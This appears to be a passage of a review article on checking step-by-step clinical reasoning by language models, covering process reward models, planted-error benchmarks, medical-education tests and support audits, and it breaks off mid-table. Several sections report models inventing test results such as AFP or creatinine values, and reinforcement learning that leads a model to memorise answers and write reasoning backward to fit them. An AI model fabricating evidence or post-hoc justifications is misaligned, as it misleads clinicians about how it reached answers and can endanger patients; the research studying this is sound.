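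Some of the errors can also be detected from a step's wording alone. The team trained a simple classifier on counts of each word in a single step, without the question or the rest of the chain. They matched correct and wrong steps for length and position. Given one of each, the classifier would rank them correctly about 75% of the time. This doesn't prove that the PRM uses the same clues, but it means that a verifier could earn part of a high score without any medical reasoning.

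### Checking notes that have no final answer

Unlike the chains in MedPRMBench, a clinical note doesn't end in an answer that can be checked against a key. Rollout labels are therefore unavailable, and planted errors are one of the few easy sources of step labels. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses planted errors to train a PRM for notes that a language model writes from a conversation between doctor and patient. (This is a different team from the one that regraded MedCalc-Bench.) The paper covers the "Assessment and Plan" section, which lists the patient's problems and what the doctor intends to do about each.

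They count the following as steps:

- the name of each problem
- each sentence under a problem
- a marker after each problem, for whether its entry is complete
- a marker after the last problem, for whether the note is complete
- a marker at the end, for the quality of the whole note

The completeness markers provide a place to label omissions. They also stop the PRM from favouring short notes that contain few errors because they say little.

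Wang and colleagues started with 1,272 conversations, almost all synthetic, and treated notes written by Gemini Pro 1.0 as correct. A later Gemini model wrote three kinds of faulty replacement: details that differ from the conversation, invented content, and vague or unhelpful sentences. A program swapped these into the notes and created a fourth kind of error by deleting sentences or whole problems. The 9,680 faulty notes average nearly five errors each. The team also paraphrased some correct sentences, which should make the PRM less likely to treat any altered wording as an error.

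In one example, a patient has neck pain after a car accident and the doctor orders an MRI. A note that leaves out the MRI gets 0.11 for completeness on that problem. A sentence that schedules the next visit in one month instead of one week gets 0.007.

Two tests of the process reward model (PRM) each used 80 conversations, with notes from a model that had not supplied the PRM's training data. In the first, the PRM had to pick the correct note from a group whose other notes contained planted errors. In the second, it had to pick the note physicians preferred from three ordinary model-written notes.

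| Verifier | Picks the note without planted errors | Picks the physicians' preferred note |
|---|---|---|
| Trained PRM | 98.8% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.8% | 50.0% |
| Random choice | Depends on the group | 33.3% |

The differences are four notes in the first test and five in the second. The preference result is also probably too high, because the team reported the PRM version that scored best on that same test. Versions trained with other setups scored as low as 35.0%.

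The method of combining step scores also affected the results. Multiplying them gave 56.2%, taking the lowest gave 45.0%, and adding them, which favours long notes, gave 37.5%.

In a further study with nine physicians, a language model wrote 2,000 notes for each of 40 conversations, and different versions of the PRM each chose one. At least three physicians compared the choices without knowing which version had made them. They preferred the notes chosen by versions that had done well on the two earlier tests, and success on the preference test seemed to matter more than success on the other.

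This is useful evidence that the tests predict something physicians care about. But the study compared PRMs only with one another, so it doesn't show how much better the chosen notes were than randomly picked ones. The physicians also didn't check whether the PRM had marked the right sentences. All nine practised internal medicine. The team also tried physicians from obstetrics and emergency medicine, who often disagreed with the internists about how long a note should be and whom it should address.

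### Planted and natural errors

The gap between 98.8% and 56.2% suggests that planted errors can be much easier to detect than ordinary differences between notes. The comparison isn't exact, since a physician may prefer a note for its style. But a note with five planted errors is unlike what a competent model usually writes, and even without special training, Gemini 1.5 Pro could nearly always recognise one.

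MedPRMBench is similarly biased towards serious errors, with 97.3% of its corrupted test chains graded Major or Critical. A rule assigns these grades based on the share of steps affected and the importance of the changed step, and no physician rated the likely harm. Zheng and colleagues also picked out 700 difficult cases with low severity scores and unchanged final answers. Eight of nine leading models did worse on these, but the average drop across all nine was only 1.5 points. Less severe planted errors are therefore not much harder to find, though this may not hold for errors that weren't planted.

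The trained PRM found 81.3% of wrong steps in expert-written chains and 69.1% in model-written ones. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the PRM isn't just recognising corrupted machine text. But the planted step may be easier to spot in an expert's chain because a language model wrote it and a person wrote the steps around it.

Zheng and colleagues suggest testing verifiers on natural errors that physicians have marked in model output. This would again require physicians to agree on which steps are wrong, a problem that planting errors avoids.

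## What medical education's reasoning assessments offer

Medical educators have long known that a student can name the right diagnosis for a poor reason, and they have designed tests that grade the reasoning. Some of these tests also allow for disagreement among experts, which is mostly not a problem with planted errors. Developers could draw step labels from the script concordance test, the key-features exam and R-IDEA, a scoring scheme for written notes.

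### Credit from a panel of experts

In a script concordance test, each question names a diagnosis, test or treatment that a doctor is considering and adds a new finding. The test-taker rates the finding's effect on that option on a scale from −2 to +2 (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*). The name comes from a theory that doctors store what they know about each illness as a "script" and compare new findings with it.

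*Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2020) gives an example in which a 45-year-old man has sudden chest pain and shortness of breath, and the doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The question is whether a swollen right leg with dilated veins makes the clot more or less likely.

The test has no single right answer. Instead, 10 to 20 experienced doctors take it separately, and their answers become the key:

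credit = experts who chose this answer / experts who chose the most popular answer

Suppose ten experts answer the question about the leg as follows:

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.5 |

If a reasoning chain states that the swollen leg makes a clot *much* more likely, that step corresponds to +2 and gets a label of 0.5, because half as many experts chose +2 as chose +1. The label comes from expert votes, unlike a soft rollout label. This method gives the minority view some credit, whereas *ER-Reason* uses the same five-point scale but reduces its physicians' answers to one agreed score.

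In the throat case, the treatment would be amoxicillin and the new finding would be the anaphylaxis. Presumably every expert would choose −2, "strongly contraindicated". A chain that prescribes the drug anyway has in effect given a different answer, so it gets no credit. But this works only if someone has written a question that pairs the drug with the allergy.

The formula also gives full credit to the most common answer even when most experts chose something else, so a label of 1 doesn't show that the experts agreed. If four experts choose +1, three choose +2 and three choose 0, then +1 earns the same credit as if all ten had chosen it. Random guessing scores higher when the experts disagree, averaging 0.20 when the panel is unanimous, 0.33 in the table above and 0.50 with the four-three-three split. The formula doesn't account for how far apart answers are on the scale, so if half the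 panel chooses −1 and half chooses +1, these opposite answers both earn full credit.

A small panel's most popular answer also depends partly on chance. Suppose 60% of all specialists would choose +1, 30% would choose +2 and 10% would choose 0, as in the table. In about 11% of panels of ten, +2 would be the most popular answer, and in another 8% it would tie with +1.

### How well the test works on students

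Test designers usually report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a test's questions rank the same people, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. Fournier and colleagues say that a one-hour test with 60 questions typically exceeds 0.75. Gudorf, Heidrich and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing decision-making skills with the Script Concordance Test (SCT)*, report 0.85 for a neurology test with 112 questions, after dropping eight that lowered its consistency.

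Those figures are for whole tests. By the standard formula relating reliability to test length, a single question from the neurology test would have a reliability of only about 0.05. A step label corresponds to a single question, so a handful of labels would be a poor measure of how well a student or a model reasons in general. A label could still be right about its particular step, because its correctness depends on the panel and not on alpha.

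The main evidence of validity is that people with more experience score higher. In the neurology test, 15 experts averaged 81.75% and 59 senior students averaged 68.92%. The same experts supplied the scoring key, which probably explains part of their lead. *The relationship between script concordance test scores* (Monnier, Bedard and colleagues, 2011) compared 129 Montreal students' scores with their overall grades from clinical training. The correlation was 0.23, so the test scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in grades.

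Critics have questioned both the answer key and what students' answers mean. Wan and colleagues report that Lineberry and colleagues warned that varying agreement among experts threatens the test's validity. On complex or controversial cases, a panel's most popular answer may change over time. Kreiter objected that no firm evidence links students' answers to the skill the test is supposed to measure, which is interpreting clinical data.

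Wan and colleagues respond to the first criticism by saying that experts vary less on simple cases. They also revise or discard any question on which the panel's answers split into two groups or spread evenly. This is sensible for an exam, but a verifier has to handle whatever cases it is given, and the discarded questions resemble the steps that physicians dispute most. A related test, described in *Empirical comparison of three assessment instruments of clinical reasoning capability*, keeps the format but allows only one correct answer per question, which simplifies scoring and removes disagreement from the answer key.

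To address Kreiter's objection, Wan and colleagues had 209 students write down their reasoning before they chose each answer. One of the researchers then compared it with the experts' reasoning:

| Credit for the answer | Answers | Reasoning matched the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,679 | 1,673 were sound |
| Partial | 700 | 696 were sound |
| None | 315 | 312 were faulty |

This agreement is strikingly high, perhaps too high, since one person did all the coding. The paper also contradicts itself about a question on whether relief from antacids made an endoscopy more appropriate for a man with stomach pain. It says that a "significant number" of students reasoned soundly but got no credit because they assumed the pain had come back, yet it counts only three such answers in the whole study. Wan and colleagues also cite a study of trainee paediatricians by Power and colleagues, which found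 both faulty reasoning behind good answers and sound reasoning behind poor ones.

### Key-features exams: grading only the decisions that matter

A key-features exam tests only the critical decisions in a case. In the throat case, the obvious one is which antibiotic to give a patient with a penicillin allergy. Under this approach, Step 2 would get a label of 0 and the other steps would get no label. A process reward model (PRM) trained this way would learn nothing from the true but unimportant remarks that fill many chains.

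The format can also handle omissions. An ordinary step label can only mark a step that was written, but an examiner with a list of key decisions can give a 0 when one is missing. This might help catch skipped prerequisites, the type of planted error that the PRM trained on MedPRMBench found least often. But an expert has to write a list for each case, and a dangerous step that isn't on the list goes unmarked.

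Monnier and colleagues also gave their students a key-features exam, but its reliability was poor. Its alpha over 12 cases was 0.36, compared with 0.67 for the script concordance test after they had removed 25 of that test's 82 questions. The key-features exam would need about 43 cases of the same quality to reach 0.67. Scores on the two tests were almost uncorrelated (0.05), even though both are meant to assess clinical reasoning.

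Monnier and colleagues suspect that their exam was badly constructed. But low reliability doesn't fully explain the result, because the usual correction for it raises the correlation only to about 0.11. With 129 students, the true correlation could be a good deal higher. The result is weak evidence about key-features exams in general, but it is a reason not to treat two tests of "clinical reasoning" as interchangeable.

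### R-IDEA: grading a written assessment

R-IDEA gives a doctor's written assessment of a patient up to ten points across four domains:

- *Interpretive summary*: a concise statement of the patient's problem.
- *Differential diagnosis*: a list of possible diagnoses that commits to the most likely one.
- *Explanation of the leading diagnosis*: the reasons for putting it first.
- *Alternative diagnoses*: the reasons for considering the others and ranking them lower.

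The developers tested R-IDEA on 252 hospital admission notes written by doctors in training. Three raters scored a fifth of the notes and agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. The developers counted a score of six or more as high-quality reasoning, and 53% of the notes reached it.

A developer could attach each domain's points to the sentences that earned them, which would give four labels per note. These labels would be coarse, since one explanation may contain both a good reason and a bad one. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* notes that such rubrics don't directly measure how well the facts of a case fit a diagnosis. R-IDEA's domains also all concern diagnosis, so a note on the throat case could earn ten points even if it then prescribed amoxicillin.

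### Language models on the same tests

McCoy and colleagues used script concordance questions to test language models in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They collected 750 questions from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, which makes it less likely that the models had seen the answers in training. The preprint gives these scores:

| Model | Score |
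|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8% |
| o1-preview | 58.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.4% |

The human comparison groups included 1,070 students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists). The models matched or beat the students on several exams but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attendings. Experts don't score 100% either, so a score of 63.6% is better than it sounds. In the worked example, the ten panel members would average 0.77 on their own question.

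AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the published study attributes the low scores to overconfidence. In *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy told ICT Health that advanced models overrate trivial details and fail to revise their conclusions when the patient's information changes. Some of the tuning meant to make models more helpful had made this worse.

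The scoring penalizes overconfidence, but the total score doesn't distinguish it from other errors. A model that answers +2 to the question about the leg gets the direction right but overstates the strength, and it loses half a point. It could lose as much on another question by getting the direction wrong. A verifier built on these questions should therefore report direction and strength separately, because a doctor would worry far more about a reversed inference than an exaggerated one.

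All four models date from 2024. AusDoc's account of the published version also mentions DeepSeek, but the results are too old to show how current models would do.

R-IDEA leads to a very different assessment of one of these models, o1-preview. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave it 20 teaching cases, each divided into four stages from the patient's arrival to the test results. At every stage, the model wrote a summary, a ranked list of diagnoses and its reasons.

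| Who wrote the assessment | Perfect R-IDEA scores |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 |
| Attending physicians | 28 of 80 |
| Residents | 16 of 72 |

Two physicians gave o1-preview's assessments the same score in 79 of 80 cases, with a kappa of 0.89. Since nearly every score was perfect, that kappa depends on only two or three assessments.

The comparison with physicians is also weaker than it appears in the table. The scores for physicians and GPT-4 came from an earlier study, according to the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024). In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects that such comparisons involve different cases and different graders. Both studies used the same 20 cases, so the first objection doesn't apply here, but a change of graders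 could account for some of the gap.

For the same cases, Brodeur and colleagues also measured what share of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared in the list written when the patient arrived, which matters more for safety than the R-IDEA scores. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4, attendings or residents. The model therefore had near-perfect R-IDEA scores but no clear advantage in spotting the most dangerous possibilities.

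Brodeur and colleagues note that newer models have replaced o1-preview and expect them to do at least as well. R-IDEA could hardly show an improvement on these cases, though, because only two assessments have room to improve. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London said more broadly, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, that he thought models had saturated such benchmarks.

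### Right diagnoses after poor lists

Rao and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 29 published cases. They released the information gradually, beginning with age, sex and symptoms, and medical students graded the answers. The models seemed much weaker in the early stages of reasoning than at the final diagnosis. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the information, but failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

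If both figures cover the same cases, each model gave an inadequate early list of possible diagnoses but the right final diagnosis in at least 70% of them. Labels based on the final answer would have missed nearly all of these inadequate lists. The models received the later findings regardless of what they had listed, so the final answer didn't have to build on the list. In a real clinic, a doctor who leaves a disease off the list may never order the test that would reveal it.

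The study combines the stages into a score called PrIME-LLM. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes it as the area of a polygon with one corner for each of five domains, scaled to a fixed range. If a₁ to a₅ are the accuracies in order around the polygon, dividing its area by the largest possible area gives

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

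This scoring method favors balanced performance across domains. A model that scores 0.8 in all five domains gets 0.64 overall, while a model with four perfect scores and a zero gets 0.60, although both average 0.8.

The reported scores range from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for Grok 4 and GPT-5. Under this formula, a model that scored 0.2 on differential diagnosis could score at most 0.68 overall, even with perfect scores on everything else. The study must therefore scale the area differently or give partial credit for incomplete lists. If it gives partial credit, the 80% failure rate reflects a strict standard, and some of the failed lists may have been nearly right. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both came out in 2025, and their developers have since released newer models.

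### A proposed rubric for the support behind each inference

None of these tests directly assesses whether each step has adequate grounds. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) includes this assessment in a broader scheme of seven domains, each scored from 1 to 5. It draws on script concordance to assess how a model revises its beliefs and on key features to assess the reasoning process.

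Their *validity* score concerns the support for each inference. Because clinical reasoning is often only probable, a step doesn't have to follow with logical certainty. It has to be defensible on the evidence available at that point, which prevents a rater from judging an early step by a later test result. The levels are roughly as follows:

| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | A fundamental error that invalidates the conclusion or could lead to harm |
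| 2 | Several unsupported inferences, or important conclusions without adequate grounds |
| 3 | One or two questionable inferences that don't change the main conclusion |
| 4 | Support for every clinically important inference |
| 5 | Consistent support, with the link to the evidence made explicit |

The amoxicillin step would give the throat chain a 1. If the experts who prepared the case had listed the allergy as a critical requirement, the step should also trigger a separate safety flag that good scores elsewhere can't cancel.

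The rubric gives one validity score to the whole response, so it doesn't show which inference failed. But a rater already has to find the unsupported inferences to choose between a 2 and a 3, so recording a verdict on each inference would take little extra work and would produce step labels. The rubric is still a proposal, and nobody has tested whether raters agree when they use it or whether its scores measure what they are meant to.

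### Whether the tests measure the same thing in a model

A test validated on students relies on facts about students that may not hold for language models. Writing out the case for and against five diagnoses takes a doctor time, so a full R-IDEA score is some evidence of care and knowledge. A language model can generate such explanations quickly, and may be prompted to do so. Brodeur and colleagues prompted o1-preview for a problem summary, a prioritised list and a justification, which closely match R-IDEA's domains. A tired resident loses points for leaving out an obvious reason, even one they had considered.

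The model results also differ between the two tests. On R-IDEA, o1-preview scored far above GPT-4, but on script concordance questions it scored below GPT-4o, a later model from the same family as GPT-4. The cases and the rival models differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they would be unexpected if both tests measured a single skill called "clinical reasoning". R-IDEA may reward complete explanations while script concordance rewards moderate judgements, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

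Reliability figures from student tests don't carry over to models either. The neurology test's alpha of 0.85 means that it separated 59 students consistently, but alpha could be much lower for a group of models that all make the same mistakes. The link between credited answers and sound reasoning also doesn't carry over. Wan and colleagues found sound reasoning behind more than 99% of their students' credited answers, but they recommend checking this again each time the test is used and in every new setting.

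Researchers could repeat that check on models by having a model explain each answer and asking several physicians to judge the explanation without seeing how much credit the answer had earned. If the physicians rejected many of the explanations behind full-credit answers, script concordance scores would be poor evidence of a model's reasoning, even if they work well for students.

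## Steps that are plausible but unsupported

A reasoning step can be plausible without evidence to support it, and a judge with no sources mostly measures plausibility. It can compare the step only with the case, the rest of the chain and what it learned in training, and a fluent step usually passes. Even the case may have little effect on the verdict, since the PRM trained on MedPRMBench hardly changed its verdicts when its developers swapped the questions.

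### Four different faults

Reviewers may object to a plausible step for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response. These steps could all appear in a chain about the patient in the throat case:

| Fault | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| False | Azithromycin is a penicillin, so she can't take it | Correct the claim |
| True in general, but without grounds in this patient | Kidney failure calls for lower doses of some antibiotics, so she needs a lower dose | Look for kidney disease in her record, and drop the step if there is none |
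| Grounded but not decisive | She has a fever, so the infection is bacterial | Keep the finding and weaken the conclusion |
| Not testable with the information at hand | She carries streptococcus harmlessly, and a virus is causing this illness | Name a test that could help to settle it |

The kidney and fever examples are the easiest to approve by mistake because part of each is correct. A reviewer could confirm from a medical source that kidney failure affects dosing, and from the record that the patient had a fever, but in both examples the inference introduced by "so" is unsupported.

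Zhao and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they check the scoring criteria in their benchmark of guideline questions and laboratory reports. Their software marks each criterion as verified, lacking sufficient evidence, or relying on evidence that doesn't apply to the case, and physicians review every finding. Physicians also wrote the criteria and supplied their sources. A model's own steps would be harder to sort because they often lack a source.

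### Right diagnoses with invented or flawed reasons

One of the corrupted chains in MedPRMBench concerns a patient with a tumour. At step 5, the chain gives a result for AFP (alpha-fetoprotein), a protein that some tumours release into the blood. This result appears nowhere in the case, but steps 8 and 9 rely on it. The chain still ends with the correct diagnosis, immature teratoma.

This chain would pass a check of the final answer, and step 5 could easily pass rollout labelling. A judge who knows tumours well might find the invented value reassuring if it is the expected one. Only a comparison with the record exposes the problem. If someone had measured the patient's AFP and got the same number, the step would have been true by luck but still unsupported.

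Zheng and colleagues give a more dangerous example of the same error. A model writes that injected contrast is safe because the patient's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is normal, but the case contains no creatinine result. The model has replaced a safety check with an invented result. The chemistry models that described nonexistent functional groups and then wrote the right molecule made a similar mistake.

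Researchers noticed some years ago that a model can give flawed reasons for a correct medical answer. In *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It answered 81.6% correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians who couldn't look anything up and 95.2% for those who could.

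The model had to describe the image, recall relevant knowledge and then reason to an answer, in separate sections. A physician from the relevant specialty checked each section against the official explanation. Of the 169 correct answers, 60 (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one section:

| Section | Correct answers with a flaw here |
|---|---|
| Image description | 27.2% |
| Medical knowledge | 8.9% |
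| Reasoning | 12.4% |

On one ophthalmology question, GPT-4V chose the right answer but gave no sound reason for excluding Argyll Robertson pupil. That condition also makes the pupils respond to near objects but not to light, so the finding was grounded but did not rule it out.

The flaw rate depends on the reviewer. When a second physician rated the 34 internal medicine cases, agreement with the first (kappa) was 0.70 for the reasoning but 0.47 for the image descriptions. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more of the questions correctly also found more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Some specialties may have had more flawed answers, but it is also likely that reviewers who know less miss plausible errors. GPT-4V is long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

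A right answer is also little evidence of how a model reached it. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a way to turn written diagnoses into graphs of findings, candidate diagnoses and the evidence that separates them. It reports that the graphs from two models were about as similar when both models were right (0.488) as when both were wrong (0.484).

### Tracing each claim back to the case

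Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, look for missing support without an answer key or a document search. Their method, which they call an audit, works as follows:

1. A program splits the chain into segments at punctuation marks. The case description counts as segment 1.
2. The program pairs each later segment with one or two earlier ones. A language model decides whether those premises alone establish the segment (*entailment*), make it plausible (*implied*), give it too little support (*neutral*) or conflict with it (*contradiction*).
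3. The program keeps the entailment and implied links and removes redundant ones. It also drops an implied link if the nearest premise is three or more segments back.
4. Starting from each segment in turn, the program searches backward for a route to the case.

The result is a hypergraph, a graph in which one link can start from several nodes together. A segment may have several alternative sets of premises, and it is supported if every premise in at least one set leads back to the case. If a recommendation depends on a diagnosis and a test result together, and nothing supports the test result, then that set of premises does not support the recommendation.

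| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Supported | At least one complete route leads back to the case |
| Unsupported | The segment has possible premises, but every route breaks |
| Orphan | The segment has no usable premises |

A segment that contradicts earlier material also fails. In the throat case, the diagnosis would make amoxicillin plausible, so the audit would catch the dangerous step only if the language model detected that the recommendation conflicts with the recorded anaphylaxis.

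"Supported" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the field, because the audit uses no outside sources. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can mark later segments as supported if they follow from a false early premise.

### The varicocele case

The paper's main example is a patient at a follow-up visit after an episode of testicular pain. He has a mild varicocele (enlarged veins beside the testicle) and meatal stenosis (a narrowed opening of the urethra). These are seven of the nine segments that the model wrote:

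| Segment | Claim | Physicians | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The improving pain suggests a benign cause | Problem: too vague | Supported |
| 4 | The varicocele may explain a dull ache | Correct | Supported |
| 5 | Without fever or sudden severe pain, an emergency is unlikely | Correct | Orphan |
| 6 | The stenosis isn't directly related to the pain | Problem: incomplete | Orphan |
| 8 | Reassure him and monitor the varicocele | Problem: misses the next steps | Unsupported |
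| 9 | Investigate the stenosis only if urinary symptoms develop | Correct | Orphan |
| 10 | No further imaging or referral is needed | Incorrect: he needs a yearly ultrasound | Unsupported |

Kohli and colleagues argue that the audit shows where the reasoning fails, because the early observations have support while the final recommendations depend on claims that have none. This account fits segment 10 reasonably well but is less convincing for segment 8. The possible premises for segment 8 were segments 4 and 5, and the route failed because segment 5 was an orphan, even though the physicians had accepted it. If the program had linked segment 5 to the case, the audit would have approved the recommendation.

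The physicians objected to segment 8 because the plan should have covered the patient's urine stream, a record of his urination, possible surgery for the stenosis and follow-up imaging. Tracing links between the segments a model wrote can't show that the model left something out.

The distance rule may explain why segment 5 became an orphan. Segment 5 comes four places after the case description, so the program would drop a direct link between them if the language model labeled it "implied" rather than "entailment". Later segments that rely directly on the patient's history can lose their links in the same way. The program also never combines more than two premises, although a diagnosis often depends on three or more findings together.

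The audit labelled 38% to 46% of medical segments as orphans, depending on the language model, compared with 26% to 32% of mathematical segments. Kohli and colleagues conclude that medical reasoning tends to fail through unanchored claims and mathematical reasoning through broken chains. That may be right, but the filter would remove more links in medicine anyway, because more medical links are only implied.

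### The audit compared with direct judges

To test the audit, a senior and a junior physician labelled 305 segments from 40 real cases in children's urology. They marked 160 as correct, 74 as incorrect and 71 as uncertain, a label that covered vague, hedged and partly true statements. Kohli and colleagues count the incorrect and uncertain segments together as problems. Their main score is

balanced F1 = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

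where a is the share of correct segments accepted and b is the share of problem segments flagged. The last column below isn't in the paper. It gives the share of problem segments flagged minus the share of correct segments flagged, the same measure of discrimination that Ghafouri used for clinical agents.

| Verifier | Correct segments accepted | Problem segments flagged | Balanced F1 | Discrimination |
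|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with GPT-OSS 120B | 52.5% | 64.1% | 0.577 | 0.17 |
| GPT-OSS 120B as judge | 95.0% | 20.7% | 0.340 | 0.16 |
| Audit with Qwen3 30B | 59.4% | 51.0% | 0.549 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 30B as judge | 95.6% | 4.1% | 0.079 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 mini as judge | 81.9% | 43.4% | 0.568 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 90.0% | 40.7% | 0.560 | 0.31 |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 0.00 |

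All eight direct judges that the team tested flagged fewer than half of the problem segments, despite an instruction in their prompt to reject unsupported steps. This is good evidence that a judge without sources tends to accept steps that are merely plausible.

The case for the audit is weaker. Balanced F1 favours a verifier whose two success rates are similar, and tossing a coin scores 0.50. With GPT-OSS 120B, the audit separates problem segments from correct ones no better than the same model does as a direct judge. The audit flags many more segments of both kinds than the direct judge, including 76 of the 160 that the physicians accepted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a slightly lower balanced F1 but separates the two kinds almost twice as well. The audit does help Qwen3 30B, which is useless as a direct judge.

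Its routes could still help a human reviewer, who can see which premise is missing and decide whether the gap is real. Kohli and colleagues describe the labels as signals for review, which is a more defensible use than automatic rejection.

### Should an unsupported step count as wrong?

A strict verifier would mark a step as wrong whenever it found no support. The argument for doing so has three premises:

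1. Every good step has grounds that someone can state.
2. Those grounds are in the patient's record or the medical literature.
3. The verifier can find them.

An experienced paediatrician may sense that a child is seriously ill before she can say why, and it would be a mistake to ignore her. Language models also leave out the grounds for some of their steps. On the laboratory reports in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, ten models earned an average of 37% of the points for applying evidence to the patient, but 17% for stating the relevant rule and naming its source. Some of their sound steps probably relied on rules they never wrote down.

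The paediatrician's impression has some basis, since she has examined the child and has a record of being right. A model that has read only the notes doesn't have the same authority, so it should be able to cite evidence in them.

Much diagnosis is abductive, meaning that a doctor proposes an explanation that would account for the findings and then tests it. When a patient suddenly becomes breathless, a doctor can reasonably suspect a blood clot in the lung before doing the scan that would confirm it. A verifier that required the scan first would reject the reasoning that leads a doctor to order it. The validity score in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* allows for such inferences, and the "implied" label in Kohli and colleagues' audit has a similar purpose.

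Even a good search misses relevant passages, and for a rare disease there may be only a few case reports. Those reports might justify considering the disease but not diagnosing it. A verifier that marked every step with such limited support as wrong would train models to favor common diagnoses, which could harm patients with rare diseases.

The best reply to all three objections is to give these steps their own label, *hypothesis*. Each hypothesis should be stated with the finding that prompted it and the test that could settle it. Any later step that depends on it should also count as provisional. "This may be a clot, so order a scan" could then pass, while "this is a clot, so start treatment" would need either the scan result or a reason not to wait for it.

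This wouldn't make the invented AFP result acceptable. "Her AFP is raised" reports a test, and a reviewer can check whether that test is in the record. The model could legitimately have written "measure her AFP" instead. Adding "possibly" to every sentence shouldn't exempt a model's output from criticism either. The physicians in Kohli and colleagues' study marked hedged statements as uncertain, and someone would still have to judge whether the proposed test was worth doing.

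The strict argument therefore goes too far, because missing support justifies withholding approval from a step but doesn't show that the step is wrong. The difference matters most in training, where a label of 0 teaches a model to avoid the idea altogether. If a step recommends a risky treatment, withholding approval should have the same immediate effect as rejecting the step, because nobody should act on it yet.

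### Reasoning written after the answer

A model can also start with the answer and write reasons to fit it. Developers often create training data this way. A prompt in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the correct answer and an instruction not to mention having received it. It also includes an instruction to question that answer if the reasoning points to a different one, but a reader of the finished chain can't tell whether the model questioned it.

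Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, study what happens when a model already remembers the answers to its training questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 MedQA questions, leaving out those that the original model solved more than half the time, and used mostly bare answers so that it would memorise them. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers then raised its MedQA accuracy from 49.5% to 61.2%. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared chains that reached the right answer on the training questions, it rated the reasoning worse than before the reinforcement learning.

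Their remedy, HIPPO, uses backward-written chains as a standard to beat. Whenever the model reaches the right answer, the same model writes several more chains with the answer in its prompt. A small language model compares the original with each of them and gives a preference between 0 and 1:

extra reward = 1 if the average preference for the original is above 0.5, otherwise 0

If the preferences are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.65 and the original earns the reward. HIPPO scored 61.7% on MedQA, barely more than ordinary reinforcement learning. Across six medical tests, it averaged 55.4%, compared with 53.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Gemini also rated HIPPO's reasoning higher, but no physicians checked the chains, so the ratings may partly reflect how convincing the text sounded.

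Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that the model had settled on an answer before reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the correct answer was already detectable in the model's early layers, and it stayed detectable while the model wrote its chain. In a separate test on mathematics, they compared two orders of writing:

gap = cost of (answer, then reasoning) − cost of (reasoning, then answer)

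The score is lower when the text is more predictable to the model, so a large positive gap suggests that reasoning comes first. On the questions the model had memorised, the gap fell from 14.8 in the original model to 0.9 after all the training. Lin and colleagues infer that the answer now came before the reasoning in about half of the chains, but an average near zero can't establish that proportion. The gap also fell from 13.7 to 4.3 on questions outside the training set, so memorised answers don't explain the whole change.

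A chain written backward from its answer may still consist entirely of supported steps. In the throat case, a model that had memorised the exam key could choose acute rheumatic fever first and then add the true statement that antibiotics lower the risk of it. A guideline would support that statement, and a verifier should accept it. But the statement would not have produced the answer, and a doctor who took it as evidence of how the model reasons could misjudge how it would handle a patient whose diagnosis it hadn't memorised.

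## Using step scores to choose answers and train models

Most developers use a verifier's step scores to pick an answer from many sampled chains, or as rewards when they train the model that writes the chains. They then report exam accuracy, which is only indirect evidence that the steps are better.

### Three ways to pick an answer

Suppose a model writes three chains for one question, and a PRM gives each chain the score of its weakest step:

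| Chain | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 |
| 2 | B | 0.5 |
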